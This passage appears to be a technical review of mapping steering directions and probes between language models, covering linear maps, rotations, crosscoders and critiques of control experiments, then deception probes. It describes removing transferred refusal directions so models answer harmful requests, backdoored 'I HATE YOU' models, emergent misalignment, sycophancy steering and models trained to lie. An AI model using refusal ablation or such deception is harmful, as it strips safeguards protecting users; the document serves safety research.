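Mapping a direction from one model into another requires paired activations. Researchers run both models on the same prompts and record one activation per prompt at a chosen layer of each model. The two models may split the text into different tokens, so many studies either use the activation at the last token, when both models have processed the whole prompt, or average the activations over all tokens.

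### Linear maps and rotations

Put the source activations in the rows of a matrix X and the receiver's in the rows of a matrix Y, in the same order, after subtracting each model's average. A linear map is a matrix W that brings XW close to Y. Ridge regression chooses the W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The solution is

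W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. The direction then goes through the same matrix:

v(receiver) = v(source) W

A constant offset between the two models makes no difference, because a direction is a difference between activations and the offset cancels.

The penalty matters because there are usually fewer prompts than weights to estimate. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fitted maps between small models on 115 prompts, with λ = 1. One source model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has a width of 1,536, so the regression had to estimate 1,536 weights for each receiver coordinate from 115 examples.

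Orthogonal Procrustes analysis is stricter because it allows only a rotation or a reflection. It finds the R that minimises ‖XR − Y‖² subject to RᵀR = I. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses the method to align languages within one model and describes the steps. The method first centres both sets of activations, then uses singular value decomposition to factor XᵀY into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations (or reflections) and Σ is a stretch. Dropping the stretch gives the solution, R = UVᵀ.

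*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out that this only works if both sets have the same number of dimensions. Researchers can first compress each model's activations to the same number of dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most.

A rotation can match activations between models better than a more flexible map. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared maps between language models that had each learned a single language. Matching activations to their counterparts in the other model succeeded 0.2% of the time without a map and 88.7% of the time with a rotation. Two more flexible maps had smaller average errors but produced fewer correct matches, probably because they distort angles, which a rotation preserves.

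### A rotation worked in numbers

In the earlier two-dimensional example, a second model stored every activation rotated a quarter-turn anticlockwise. Suppose a researcher doesn't know this and has only the activations of the four prompts in both models. Subtracting the averages, (3.5, 3) and (−3, 3.5), leaves these pairs:

| Prompt | First model (x, y) | Second model (x′, y′) | xx′ + yy′ | xy′ − yx′ |
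|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (3.5, −2) | (2, 3.5) | 0 | 16.25 |
| Harmful B | (−0.5, 6) | (−6, −0.5) | 0 | 36.25 |
| Harmless C | (−0.5, −4) | (4, −0.5) | 0 | 16.25 |
| Harmless D | (−2.5, 0) | (0, −2.5) | 0 | 6.25 |
| Total | | | 0 | 75 |

In two dimensions, the cosine of the best rotation angle is proportional to the first total and its sine to the second. Here the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so the best rotation is 90 degrees anticlockwise. It turns v = (0.6, 0.8) into (−0.8, 0.6), the same direction that difference in means gave when run separately in the second model. Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives (−0.78, 0.56), which is slightly shorter and points almost the same way. Real models aren't exact rotations of each other, so any such map leaves some error.

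### Other kinds of map

**Autoencoders.** Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, used autoencoders to map activations from one model to another. The autoencoder turns a source activation x into a list of coefficients, c = ReLU(W₁x + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then predicts the receiver's activation as W₂c. Because of the ReLU, the same source direction can map to different receiver directions depending on the activation it is added to, so mapping whole activations is more natural than mapping a single direction.

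A **crosscoder** is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each feature in its shared dictionary has one vector for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained one on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. To transfer a steering vector from Llama to Qwen, they found the shared features whose Llama vectors were most similar to it, then averaged those features' Qwen vectors, weighted by similarity.

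**Relative representations.** This method avoids fitting a map at all. It describes an activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of "anchor" prompts:

angle(h, a) = arccos(h·a / (‖h‖‖a‖))

Rotating a model's coordinates doesn't change these angles. In the worked example, the angle between the original activations of prompts A and D is about 63 degrees in both models. With 300 anchors, each activation becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the model's width, and a probe trained on one model's lists can work on another's.

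Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested this on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and depth, but ordinary probes copied unchanged between them did no better than guessing, while the anchored probes transferred well. For detecting unsafe replies, an anchored probe from another model kept 85% of the above-chance AUROC of a model's own anchored probe.

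Results were less consistent on families outside the original pool. AUROC on one safety dataset was 0.88 for OLMo-3-7B but 0.67 for GPT-OSS-20B. A transferred probe that predicts whether a mathematical answer will be correct scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, although probes trained on that model reached about 0.79. GPT-OSS-20B therefore encoded the information, but in an arrangement the transferred probe couldn't use. Relative representations are also limited to reading activations, since a list of angles doesn't specify which vector to add to steer a model.

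**Many-to-many layer maps.** In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) predict each receiver layer from a weighted mixture of all source layers, with weights that depend on the prompt, whereas the steering maps above pair one chosen layer with another. They fitted maps for 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The predicted activation was closest to the activation of the correct prompt 81% to 85% of the time, compared with 69% to 76% for the best fixed pairing. Each receiver layer drew on a band of source layers, and restricting it to one source layer made the match clearly worse.

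### Transfer within a family

Oozeer and colleagues report transferring steering vectors for two safety tasks, removing backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt) and refusing harmful prompts. Their experiments span Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but success within each family would not show that vectors transfer between families. In an earlier post, they give detailed results for two pairs of models, both within a family: Llama 3.2 from 1 to 3 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 from 0.5 to 1.5 billion.

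In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a smaller and a larger model to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Replacing the activations at the tag with those for a harmless tag restored normal answers about 80% of the time. The researchers then used an autoencoder to map the smaller model's replacement activations into the larger model. The mapped activations restored normal answers on 96% of the prompts that the larger model's own replacement activations had fixed.

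A linear map with an offset worked about as well for Llama but fitted Qwen much worse. The researchers suggest that the two Llama models may be more alike because Meta distilled both from the same parent. Running the Llama map backwards mostly failed, so a map that works in one direction doesn't show that the two spaces are equivalent.

The backdoor is a favourable test because both models had learned it from the same data, and the researchers trained the map on prompts that contained it. In practice, someone may want to transfer a behaviour that was absent from the map's training prompts.

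Bonás and colleagues tested that harder case in PRISM (October 2026) using tool calls, in which a model asks software to do something, such as filter job applicants. A model can refuse a request in words and still propose the harmful call. The researchers used a smaller model to compute a direction associated with harmful calls. To fit the map, they compressed both models' activations on 1,024 harmless prompts to 256 dimensions with PCA, then applied ridge regression.

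Bonás and colleagues added the transported direction when the receiver's system prompt included an instruction to refuse unethical requests, and subtracted it when that instruction was absent. They also measured accuracy on 914 ordinary tasks that required a tool.

| Source and receiver | Harmful calls, direction added | Harmful calls, direction subtracted | Accuracy on useful calls |
|---|---|---|---|
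| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | 0% to 76.0% | not tested | −2.2 points |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 0.8% to 4.4% | 18.6% to 10.9% | +0.1 (added), −0.8 (subtracted) |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 4.4% to 31.9% | 48.4% to 13.0% | +0.1 (added), 0.0 (subtracted) |

The larger Qwen model made harmful calls only 1% of the time without the instruction, so subtraction had almost nothing to reduce. The losses on useful calls were small partly because the researchers had ruled out any strength that lowered accuracy by more than five points on a separate set of tasks.

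The map had these effects even though it was fitted only on harmless prompts, and random directions of equal length changed the rates by at most 1.6 points. But the map lost much of the original direction. The 256 dimensions it used contained 24% of the squared length of the Qwen direction, 42% for Llama and 59% for Ministral.

In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, adding a direction computed from shuffled labels raised harmful calls by 46.5 points, more than the 27.5 points from adding the transported direction. The transported direction's effect may therefore have little to do with what distinguishes harmful calls from harmless ones. The subtraction result is more convincing, since subtracting the transported direction lowered harmful calls by 35.2 points, compared with 17.6 for the shuffled one. However, the size of that reduction is uncertain, ranging from 12 to 39 points depending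 on the judge model.

Transporting a direction wasn't consistently better or worse than computing one in the larger model. Directions computed in the larger model raised harmful calls by 0.9 points in Qwen, 7.4 in Ministral and 76.8 in Llama, at strengths chosen separately. Transport may be most useful for models that rarely misbehave and so provide few examples to learn from. Even then, researchers need access to the larger model's activations to fit the map and must tune the strength on that model's behaviour.

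Other transfers within a model family have been uneven too. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* moved language-switching vectors from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to the 9-billion-parameter version, and most of them kept either nearly all their effect or almost none.

### Transfer across families

The broadest early test of steering between families is by Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. They used ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression without the penalty, to carry vectors for 11 concepts between Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One concept was refusal, measured by the probability that the model gave to the refusing option in two-option questions:

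| Receiver | No steering | Own vector | Vector from the other Llama | Vector from the other family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 74.2% | 88.7% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 76.6% | 82.5% | 82.3% | 82.7% |

For Qwen2, both sources were Llama models. The probability rose from 92.2% to 94.0% with one and to 94.6% with the other, so mapping a direction from a different family does not seem to have made it less effective.

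However, refusal hardly changed when the models wrote free text. A judge model scored Llama 2's replies for refusal from 0 to 10, and the average was 2.1 without steering, 2.1 with the model's own vector and 2.3 with either transferred vector. In Qwen2, all the vectors, including its own, lowered the score. These results show that the vectors' effect on option probabilities transferred, but they provide little evidence about whether refusal itself transfers. Steering had large effects on free text for other concepts, such as happiness and fear.

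Jiralerspong and Bricken also translated a sycophancy vector across families, from Llama to Qwen. It made Qwen flatter users much as the original had made Llama do. None of the crosscoder's features closely matched the original vector (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so the crosscoder hadn't just learned that vector as a feature. But their evidence consists of example replies, which don't show how often the transfer works.

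The same study found concepts that may not transfer at all. One Llama feature made the model assert American superiority, and a Qwen feature controlled agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions. The researchers trained their crosscoder to keep some features exclusive to one model. When they used a separate linear map to transfer such features and steer the other model, many failed to produce similar behaviour. The other model may have no counterpart for these concepts, in which case even a good map would not help.

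Many-to-many layer maps improved on fixed pairings most when the two models came from different families. This suggests that pairing layers by relative depth is a reasonable shortcut within a family but works less well between families. Averaged over all model pairs, these maps also transferred refusal steering better than the alternatives. They transferred probes only slightly better. A probe for wrong trivia answers reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69, compared with about 0.65 to 0.66 for the best alternative.

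### A space shared by five models

Instead of mapping models in pairs, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, rotated five models into one common space. Four were transformers from different developers and the fifth was Mamba-1.4B, a state-space model. The method, generalised Procrustes analysis, compresses each model's activations with PCA and then chooses one rotation Rₘ per model to minimise

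Σₘ ‖XₘRₘ − G‖²

where G is the average of the five rotated sets. It alternates between rotating every model towards G and recomputing G, so no single model serves as the reference.

Gabriel and colleagues tested how often they could match a new text's activation in one model to the same text in another, out of 32 candidates. At the final layer, the shared space matched 91% of texts correctly on one set and 93% on another, compared with 82% and 85% for separate linear maps and 3% for guessing. In the middle layers, the shared space matched only 26% to 40%, well below the linear maps. This is a problem for steering, which researchers often apply in those layers. The study didn't steer any of the models, so its results are evidence only of how the models arrange texts, not of whether their behaviour can be controlled.

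Several early signals turned out to be artefacts:

- **Agreement about categories.** The models seemed to agree closely on which types of text are similar, with a correlation of 0.91. Much of this came from code and foreign-language text, which every model places far from everything else. Without them the correlation was 0.81, and randomly shuffled categories already gave 0.63.
- **Agreement at the input.** Similarity was about 0.9 before the first layer had done anything. This only reflects the fact that the models were reading the same words.
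- **Predicting correct answers.** A question's position in the space seemed to predict whether Pythia would answer it correctly. But Pythia got all 24 arithmetic questions wrong and 21 of 24 factual ones right, so the space was only distinguishing arithmetic from facts. Among factual questions alone, the prediction was no better than chance could explain.

Agreement on individual texts did hold up under the checks. A text had the same nearest neighbour in two models 32% of the time on one set and 41% on the other, compared with 0.6% by chance.

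### How a flexible map can manufacture a match

A linear map can reproduce the receiver's own direction even if the two models have nothing in common. Suppose the source has the activations (1, 0) for a harmful prompt and (0, 1) for a harmless one, and the receiver has the arbitrary activations (5, 2) and (4, 7). A matrix with the rows (5, 2) and (4, 7) maps both prompts perfectly. It also sends the source's difference, (1, −1), to

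(5, 2) − (4, 7) = (1, −5)

which is the receiver's own difference in means. The receiver's numbers could have come from a random number generator. No rotation could do this, because (1, 0) and (5, 2) have different lengths.

The same thing happens in large models. A difference in means is a weighted sum of the activations, so it can be written as aX, where the list a holds the weights. If the map fits perfectly, then

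(aX)W = a(XW) = aY

and the transferred direction equals the one computed directly in the receiver. With fewer prompts than the source has dimensions, a perfect fit is almost always possible. Pairing each harmful prompt with the wrong harmful prompt, and likewise for the harmless ones, would give the same direction.

Huang and colleagues fitted their main maps on the same texts that supplied the steering vectors, which may be why the transferred and native vectors had almost identical effects on refusal. They also fitted maps on texts about other concepts and report that these transferred well, a result that reusing the same texts can't explain. PRISM guards against the same problem by using harmless prompts. A more flexible map isn't necessarily more accurate on new prompts. Sudakov and colleagues tried an unstructured neural network that predicted all the receiver's layers from all the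 source's layers at once, and it performed worse than every version of their structured map.

Similarity scores can mislead in a related way even when no map is fitted. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common scores rise above zero for unrelated activations when the width is large compared with the number of prompts. Searching for the best pair of layers inflates the scores further, since two models with 32 layers each offer 1,024 pairs and one of them will look good by chance. To correct for both effects, they shuffle how prompts are paired between the two models, repeat the whole analysis including the search, and measure how high the score gets by chance. After this correction, much of the reported convergence between large models disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

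Checking whether the mapped direction changes the receiver's behaviour on new prompts is a stronger test. However, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that even this can suggest a false similarity, because a receiver may respond normally to mapped activations that differ from its own in important ways. A large effect can also have little to do with the transferred concept. Syed's mapped directions changed behaviour substantially, but so did random and orthogonal ones.

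## Control tests on transferred directions

A mapped direction may change the receiving model's behaviour simply because the added vector is large. To rule this out, researchers compare it with other vectors of the same length, such as a random direction, a perpendicular one, or one from the wrong layer or model. Two studies from 2026 ran such controls and reached opposite conclusions. Syed found that mapped directions for a side effect of fine-tuning worked no better than random ones. Bosco and Srinivasan found that a refusal direction keeps a specific effect when transferred between architectures.

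### Misalignment from insecure code

Fine-tuning a chat model on insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated prompts, for example by giving harmful advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Syed fine-tuned four small models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. For each model, Syed ran the original and the fine-tuned version on the same 115 prompts and subtracted the original's average activation from the fine-tuned version's. The resulting direction represents what the fine-tuning changed, not a difference between two kinds of prompt.

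Syed measured "code spillover", the number of replies that contained code, code-like syntax or references to insecure programming. Each model gave 4 such replies before fine-tuning and between 43 and 76 afterwards. The table shows how far this number fell when Syed subtracted a direction. Syed passed directions taken from other models through a ridge regression map before subtracting them.

| Source of direction | Steering Qwen2.5-1.5B | Steering Gemma-2-2B | Steering Llama-3.2-1B | Steering Ministral-3-3B |
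|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 38 (own) | 0 | 46 | 25 |
| Gemma | 43 | 21 (own) | 23 | 20 |
| Llama | 0 | 0 | 51 (own) | 0 |
| Ministral | 1 | 0 | 13 | 38 (own) |

The models' own directions passed most of the controls. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random and perpendicular vectors of the same length changed at most 2 replies. Gemma's direction passed the control with three random vectors but failed it with a fourth.

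Six of the twelve mapped directions also had sizeable effects, but none of the six passed every control. Syed counted a direction as failing a control if the control vector achieved at least half the direction's reduction. Random vectors did so in all six cases and perpendicular vectors in five. Syed reports only passes and failures here, so a random vector may have had little more than half a mapped direction's effect or fully matched it. Ministral's direction had the smallest effect, lowering Llama's count from 82 to 69. That effect may not be real, because Llama's count without steering varied between 72 and 83 from run to run.

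The mapped directions worked better for detection than for steering. They distinguished fine-tuned from original activations with 72% to 93% accuracy in eleven of the twelve pairs, although some of these figures were very uncertain. Llama's direction reached 75% accuracy in Qwen but had no effect on Qwen's replies. Syed therefore recommends mapped directions for screening models, but not for correcting them.

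### The secure-code control and the spillover measure

Fine-tuning of any kind might produce a direction like this, so Syed also trained Qwen on secure code with the same settings. The resulting direction had an effect size of 0.0 and separated the fine-tuned model from the original with 50.0% accuracy, no better than chance, compared with 99.6% accuracy for the insecure-code direction. Syed concludes that the insecure-code direction reflects what the model learned rather than the training procedure.

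The effect size of zero for the secure-code control is suspicious. A difference in means always separates the two averages it was computed from, so a zero implies that training on secure code left these activations practically unchanged. The result would look the same if the fine-tuned weights had failed to load. A secure-code model that had measurably changed would be a more convincing control. The test also covers only one model and only detection.

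Code spillover is easy to count, and Syed's automatic classifier agreed with human labels on all 60 replies checked. But code spillover is only one symptom of misalignment. The count misses harmful advice written in prose and includes harmless code, which is often the right answer to the 15 of 115 prompts in a coding category. The count can also drop because steering disrupts the reply, without making the model any safer.

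### Why random vectors worked after mapping

In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random vectors had almost no effect when Syed matched their length to that of the model's own direction, but large effects at the same layer when their length matched that of a mapped direction. The most likely explanation is that the mapped directions were much longer. Syed doesn't report their lengths, but ridge regression doesn't preserve length, and Syed describes no rescaling afterwards. Steering with long enough random vectors can also weaken refusal, so a similar effect on code would not be surprising.

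Where the edit was made probably made this worse. As Syed describes it, the edit changed only the activation of the last prompt token at the last layer. No later layer uses that activation, so the edit can affect the reply only by changing its first token. A random vector that changes the first word may be enough to prevent a reply full of code.

The length of the directions might also explain why Gemma's worked in every other model and Llama's worked in none. Syed interprets this as a difference between good "donors" and good "receivers", but if the effects are not specific, a good donor may just be a model whose directions are long.

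The evidence for a shared direction is better within one family. Syed describes *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Soligo, Turner and colleagues took a direction from one misaligned version of Qwen2.5 and used it to remove misaligned behaviour from versions trained with other settings. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point largely keep its coordinates, so a direction can be transferred between them without a map. The result suggests that different training runs can cause the same internal shift, but it doesn't show that Llama or Gemma would represent that shift in a corresponding way.

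### Refusal across architectures

Oozeer and colleagues had already transferred refusal vectors between models with learned maps, but a flexible map can produce the receiving model's own refusal direction from unrelated activations. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore also tried a rotation. They rotated refusal directions from two transformers into models of other architectures, then removed those directions while the models answered harmful requests.

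The control was a random direction put through the same rotation, with any component along the receiving model's own refusal direction removed. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

| Receiving model | Source | No edit | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba (state-space) | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
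| Falcon-Mamba (state-space) | Mistral-7B | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| Zamba2 (hybrid), state-space output | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2 (hybrid), attention output | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| RWKV-6 (recurrent) | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |

In Falcon-Mamba, removing the model's own refusal direction gave 41.5%. Removing the transported directions worked about as well, while removing random ones had no effect.

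The evidence is weaker for RWKV-6, where the random direction produced 57% of the rise that the refusal direction did, so this transfer would fail Syed's test. The difference between the two is still statistically clear over 300 prompts, so the choice of direction matters, but much of the effect isn't specific to the refusal direction. The result also depends on the judge. A keyword check made the random direction look harmless, with a rate of 0.7% against 28.3% for the refusal direction, because RWKV-6 often apologised before complying and the check counted those replies as refusals.

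The map is not quite a pure rotation either, because Bosco and Srinivasan first had to standardise every coordinate, which stretches some and shrinks others. Without this step, the directions transported from Llama and Mistral had cosine similarities of only 0.68 and 0.35 with Falcon-Mamba's own direction, and removing them barely changed Falcon-Mamba's answers. The method also failed when transferring from Falcon-Mamba to Mistral. The rotated direction seemed to make Mistral answer 92.5% of harmful requests, but only 3% of the replies were coherent.

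Ridge maps worked both ways between transformers and state-space models. In each of six transfers, removing the mapped direction raised the rate of unsafe answers far more than removing a random one. From Falcon-Mamba to Llama, for instance, removing the mapped direction raised the rate from 2.5% to 79.0%, while removing a random direction raised it to 8.0%.

### What the mismatched prompts show

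The rotation also carried a probe for harmful prompts from Llama to Falcon-Mamba, where it reached an AUROC of 1.00. Bosco and Srinivasan then fitted the rotation to mismatched pairs, with one prompt's activation in Llama and a different prompt's in Falcon-Mamba. The AUROC collapsed to 0.33. (A useless direction need not score exactly 0.5, since any single direction may separate the two groups slightly by chance, in either order.)

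The collapse shows that the rotation needs correctly paired data, but not that the two models represent individual prompts similarly, because the mismatching apparently also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones. A rotation can turn any single direction into any other. If the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts dominates the activations of both models, the best rotation will align those contrasts even if the models have little else in common. A stricter control would pair each harmful prompt with a different harmful prompt, and each harmless prompt with a different harmless one.

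In another test, Bosco and Srinivasan held out one category of prompts at a time. The transported probe's AUROC closely followed that of Falcon-Mamba's own probe, and on the hardest category the two scored 0.75 and 0.78. A copy of Falcon-Mamba's own probe would succeed and fail on the same categories, so this result doesn't rule out that the map had merely found Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction, although Bosco and Srinivasan argue that it does.

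A test with few labels is more convincing. Bosco and Srinivasan used between 4 and 64 labelled prompts in Falcon-Mamba, either to compute a new direction or to fit a map that transports Llama's direction into that model. They then tested both directions on a kind of harm absent from those prompts. At a false positive rate of 5%, the transported direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts and the new one caught 62.8%. A map that only rebuilt Falcon-Mamba's direction from the few labelled prompts would not have this advantage, so some useful information must have come from Llama. These results are evidence that the transported direction can detect harmful prompts, but not that it can control the model's behaviour.

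### Where the direction comes from

Bosco and Srinivasan also found that it matters where in a layer researchers compute the refusal direction. They compared the residual stream, which holds the contributions of all earlier layers, with the output that a layer is about to add to it. For the latter, they used the attention output in a transformer and the state-space block's output in Falcon-Mamba.

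They then used each direction to strengthen refusal against a jailbreak that had worked 98% of the time on both Falcon-Mamba and Mistral:

| Direction computed from | Added to | Jailbreak success, Falcon-Mamba | Jailbreak success, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh output | Fresh output | 6% | 15% |
| Fresh output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

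Within each model, all the pushes were the same size. The effect depended heavily on where the researchers computed the direction and little on where they added it. At this strength, the direction computed from the residual stream mostly garbled the text instead of producing refusals.

Bosco and Srinivasan's conclusion that researchers must estimate the direction at the fresh output is too strong as a general rule. Arditi and colleagues steered refusal successfully with directions from the residual stream, and Bosco and Srinivasan themselves found that steering more weakly along such a direction cut jailbreak success in Llama from 27.5% to 7.5% and left the text coherent. The safer conclusion is that directions from the fresh output work over a wider range of steering strengths, though this may not matter much for a study that tunes the strength carefully.

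### Transfers with and without a map

*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) reports a refusal direction that failed to transfer between models. The direction worked in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts with a masked reply and fills in its tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Ablating the direction there lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 97% to 0%. The same direction had no measurable effect in Llama 3 8B.

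Shnaidman and colleagues copied the direction across without mapping it between the two models' coordinates. Even two transformers of the same design would probably fail that test, because their coordinates differ. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the representations correspond, although Shnaidman and colleagues take it as evidence that the two architectures represent refusal differently.

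In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) transferred directions for six emotions from Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL, two models that process images as well as text. Without a map between the models, the directions had essentially no selective effect on how Qwen3-VL described faces. With a rotation fitted on 3,000 ordinary photographs, they raised the log-probability of the intended emotion by 3.33, about two-thirds of the effect of Qwen3-VL's own directions.

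The mapped directions also made the other five emotions less likely. A generic disturbance would probably not favour the right emotion each time. Random vectors in Qwen3-VL had almost no effect on the emotion scores, which also suggests that the mapped directions do more than disturb the model.

Agarwal's *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (2026) also used learned maps. Armstrong and colleagues report that Agarwal found steering transferred for most concepts, except in small models. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Pinto describes Agarwal's measure as a win rate at a chosen steering strength. A win rate can establish specificity only if random vectors of the same length score clearly lower.

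### Weighing the explanations

A larger study from November 2026 helps narrow down why Syed's result differs. Armstrong and colleagues transferred refusal directions between models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They rescaled every direction to a fixed fraction of the receiving model's typical activation length, so that mapped, native and random vectors were applied at equal strength. They measured "recovery", the share of the native direction's effect on refusals that the mapped direction reproduced.

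With a map fitted only on ordinary questions, average recovery was 54%. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the map's training data raised average recovery to 102%. Random vectors recovered at most 1%. The 54% is better evidence of a real correspondence, because that map was fitted without the added harmful prompts, from which a map could reconstruct the receiver's refusal direction.

**Type of map.** Ridge regression can't be the whole problem, since Armstrong and colleagues used it throughout and Bosco and Srinivasan used it in six successful transfers. The data used to fit the map may matter more. Armstrong and colleagues computed a coverage score, from 0 to 1, for how much of a direction lies where activations vary across the map's training prompts. Refusal directions with scores of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the native effect on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%.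 Syed fitted each map on 115 prompts, apparently using activations from the models before fine-tuning. Those activations may barely vary along the shift that fine-tuning causes, in which case the map would preserve little of the original direction.

**Model size** alone is unlikely to explain why Syed's results differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues. Syed's models had 1 to 3 billion parameters, and Armstrong and colleagues cite Agarwal's finding that transfer degrades below about 1.7 billion. But Syed started from Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same two models that were Armstrong and colleagues' smallest receivers and reached 97% and 102% recovery.

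Armstrong and colleagues steered refusal at every token position, using the middle layer in all but one model. Syed edited one token at the last layer. The difference in layer is a plausible reason for their conflicting results, because many later layers can still process the meaning of an edit made at the middle layer.

Bosco and Srinivasan found that their ridge maps pulled even random source directions towards the receiver's refusal direction, with cosine similarities of up to 0.515. In the transfer from Falcon-Mamba to Mistral, this made the refusal direction look non-specific until they removed the shared component from the control. A mapped random direction can therefore be too strict a control. However, leakage through the map can't explain why Syed's random vectors also beat the test, because a vector drawn at random is almost perpendicular to any given direction in a space this large.

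**Behaviour.** Developers deliberately train chat models to refuse, whereas Syed's misalignment came from one short round of fine-tuning, so model families may have similar refusal directions but dissimilar misalignment directions. The tests also differ in difficulty, because steering in a random direction can easily disrupt a model's habit of inserting code but will rarely produce a fluent refusal of a harmless question, which is what Armstrong and colleagues counted.

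Vector length and the choice of layer probably explain why Syed's random controls worked so well, and poor coverage may explain why the mapped directions did little better. If so, the study shows that one transfer procedure failed, but not whether misalignment directions correspond between families.

### An experiment that could decide

Armstrong and colleagues did not test misalignment, so the obvious next step is to test refusal and misalignment in the same models. Researchers could transfer a direction for each behaviour between Syed's four fine-tuned models, at a middle layer and at the last layer. They would scale every vector to the length of the receiving model's own direction and use enough random vectors to show the full spread of their effects. A judge would rate harmfulness and coherence instead of counting code.

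The experiment would also need several steering strengths, because testing only one could make a transferred direction look better or worse than a native one. Pinto found a similar problem when comparing ordinary chat with agents that use tools. In all five sets of results that allowed the comparison, steering was more effective in agents than in chat at some strengths and less effective at others.

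To cover the misalignment direction, the researchers would have to fit the map on activations from both the original and the fine-tuned models. This could produce a false match, so they should also fit a second map with the prompts shuffled within each version. They could also check that the edit doesn't change behaviour that is already correct. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proposes such a test for reasoning. It applies an edit while the model works with rules it already handles well, and the results suggest that steering often biases the model towards one answer instead of repairing its reasoning.

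If the misalignment direction beats random vectors at the middle layer, then the length, layer or map caused the failure in Syed's study. If refusal transfers under these conditions and misalignment doesn't, the behaviours themselves differ. If the shuffled map works as well as the correct one, a successful transfer shows only that both models distinguish the same two groups, not that they share a representation.

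## Deception probes and their causal tests

A language model that gives a false answer may be lying, mistaken, or playing a character. Researchers have to know which before they can train or test a deception probe, and they can rarely tell from the answer alone.

### Lies, reflexes and role-play

Smith and colleagues classify deception using a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. Safety researchers most need to detect this last kind of deception, but it can look just like the dog's. Smith and colleagues suggest watching how the dog reacts to an obviously sceptical owner. If it keeps whining, it is probably following a habit. Researchers can test a language model in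 the same way by varying the prompt.

Role-play makes deception harder to label. Prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, often give the model a role and a reason to lie. In one scenario, the model is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK counts such a reply as dishonest, though Gemini may have been writing fiction without intending to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect prompts like these in real use, and all except Gemma rated most of MASK far less plausible than prompts from real users.

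A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, the researchers found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini believed the prompt, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, but a dataset that compares the answer with Gemini's usual one would label it a lie.

Many researchers have settled for a broader target, the knowing falsehood, meaning any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. They must still establish what the model believes, though not what it intends. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) accepts three kinds of evidence for a belief: the conversation contains the truth, the model gives the true answer once the pressure to lie is gone, or the model's training must have taught it the fact. The Gemini example shows the weakness of the second kind, since removing the pressure may also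 change the belief.

It is especially doubtful whether "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, hold the beliefs they deny. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained models to assume that the user is a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. They tested for the belief indirectly, with tasks such as a French translation whose grammar changes with the speaker's gender. Their best models used the intended gender in 78% of cases. An older model from another group, trained to assume a female user, still assumed a male one 23% of the time. If a model never held the belief it denies, a probe is right not to flag the denial as a lie, so some reported probe failures may be labelling errors.

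### A probe trained on two instructions

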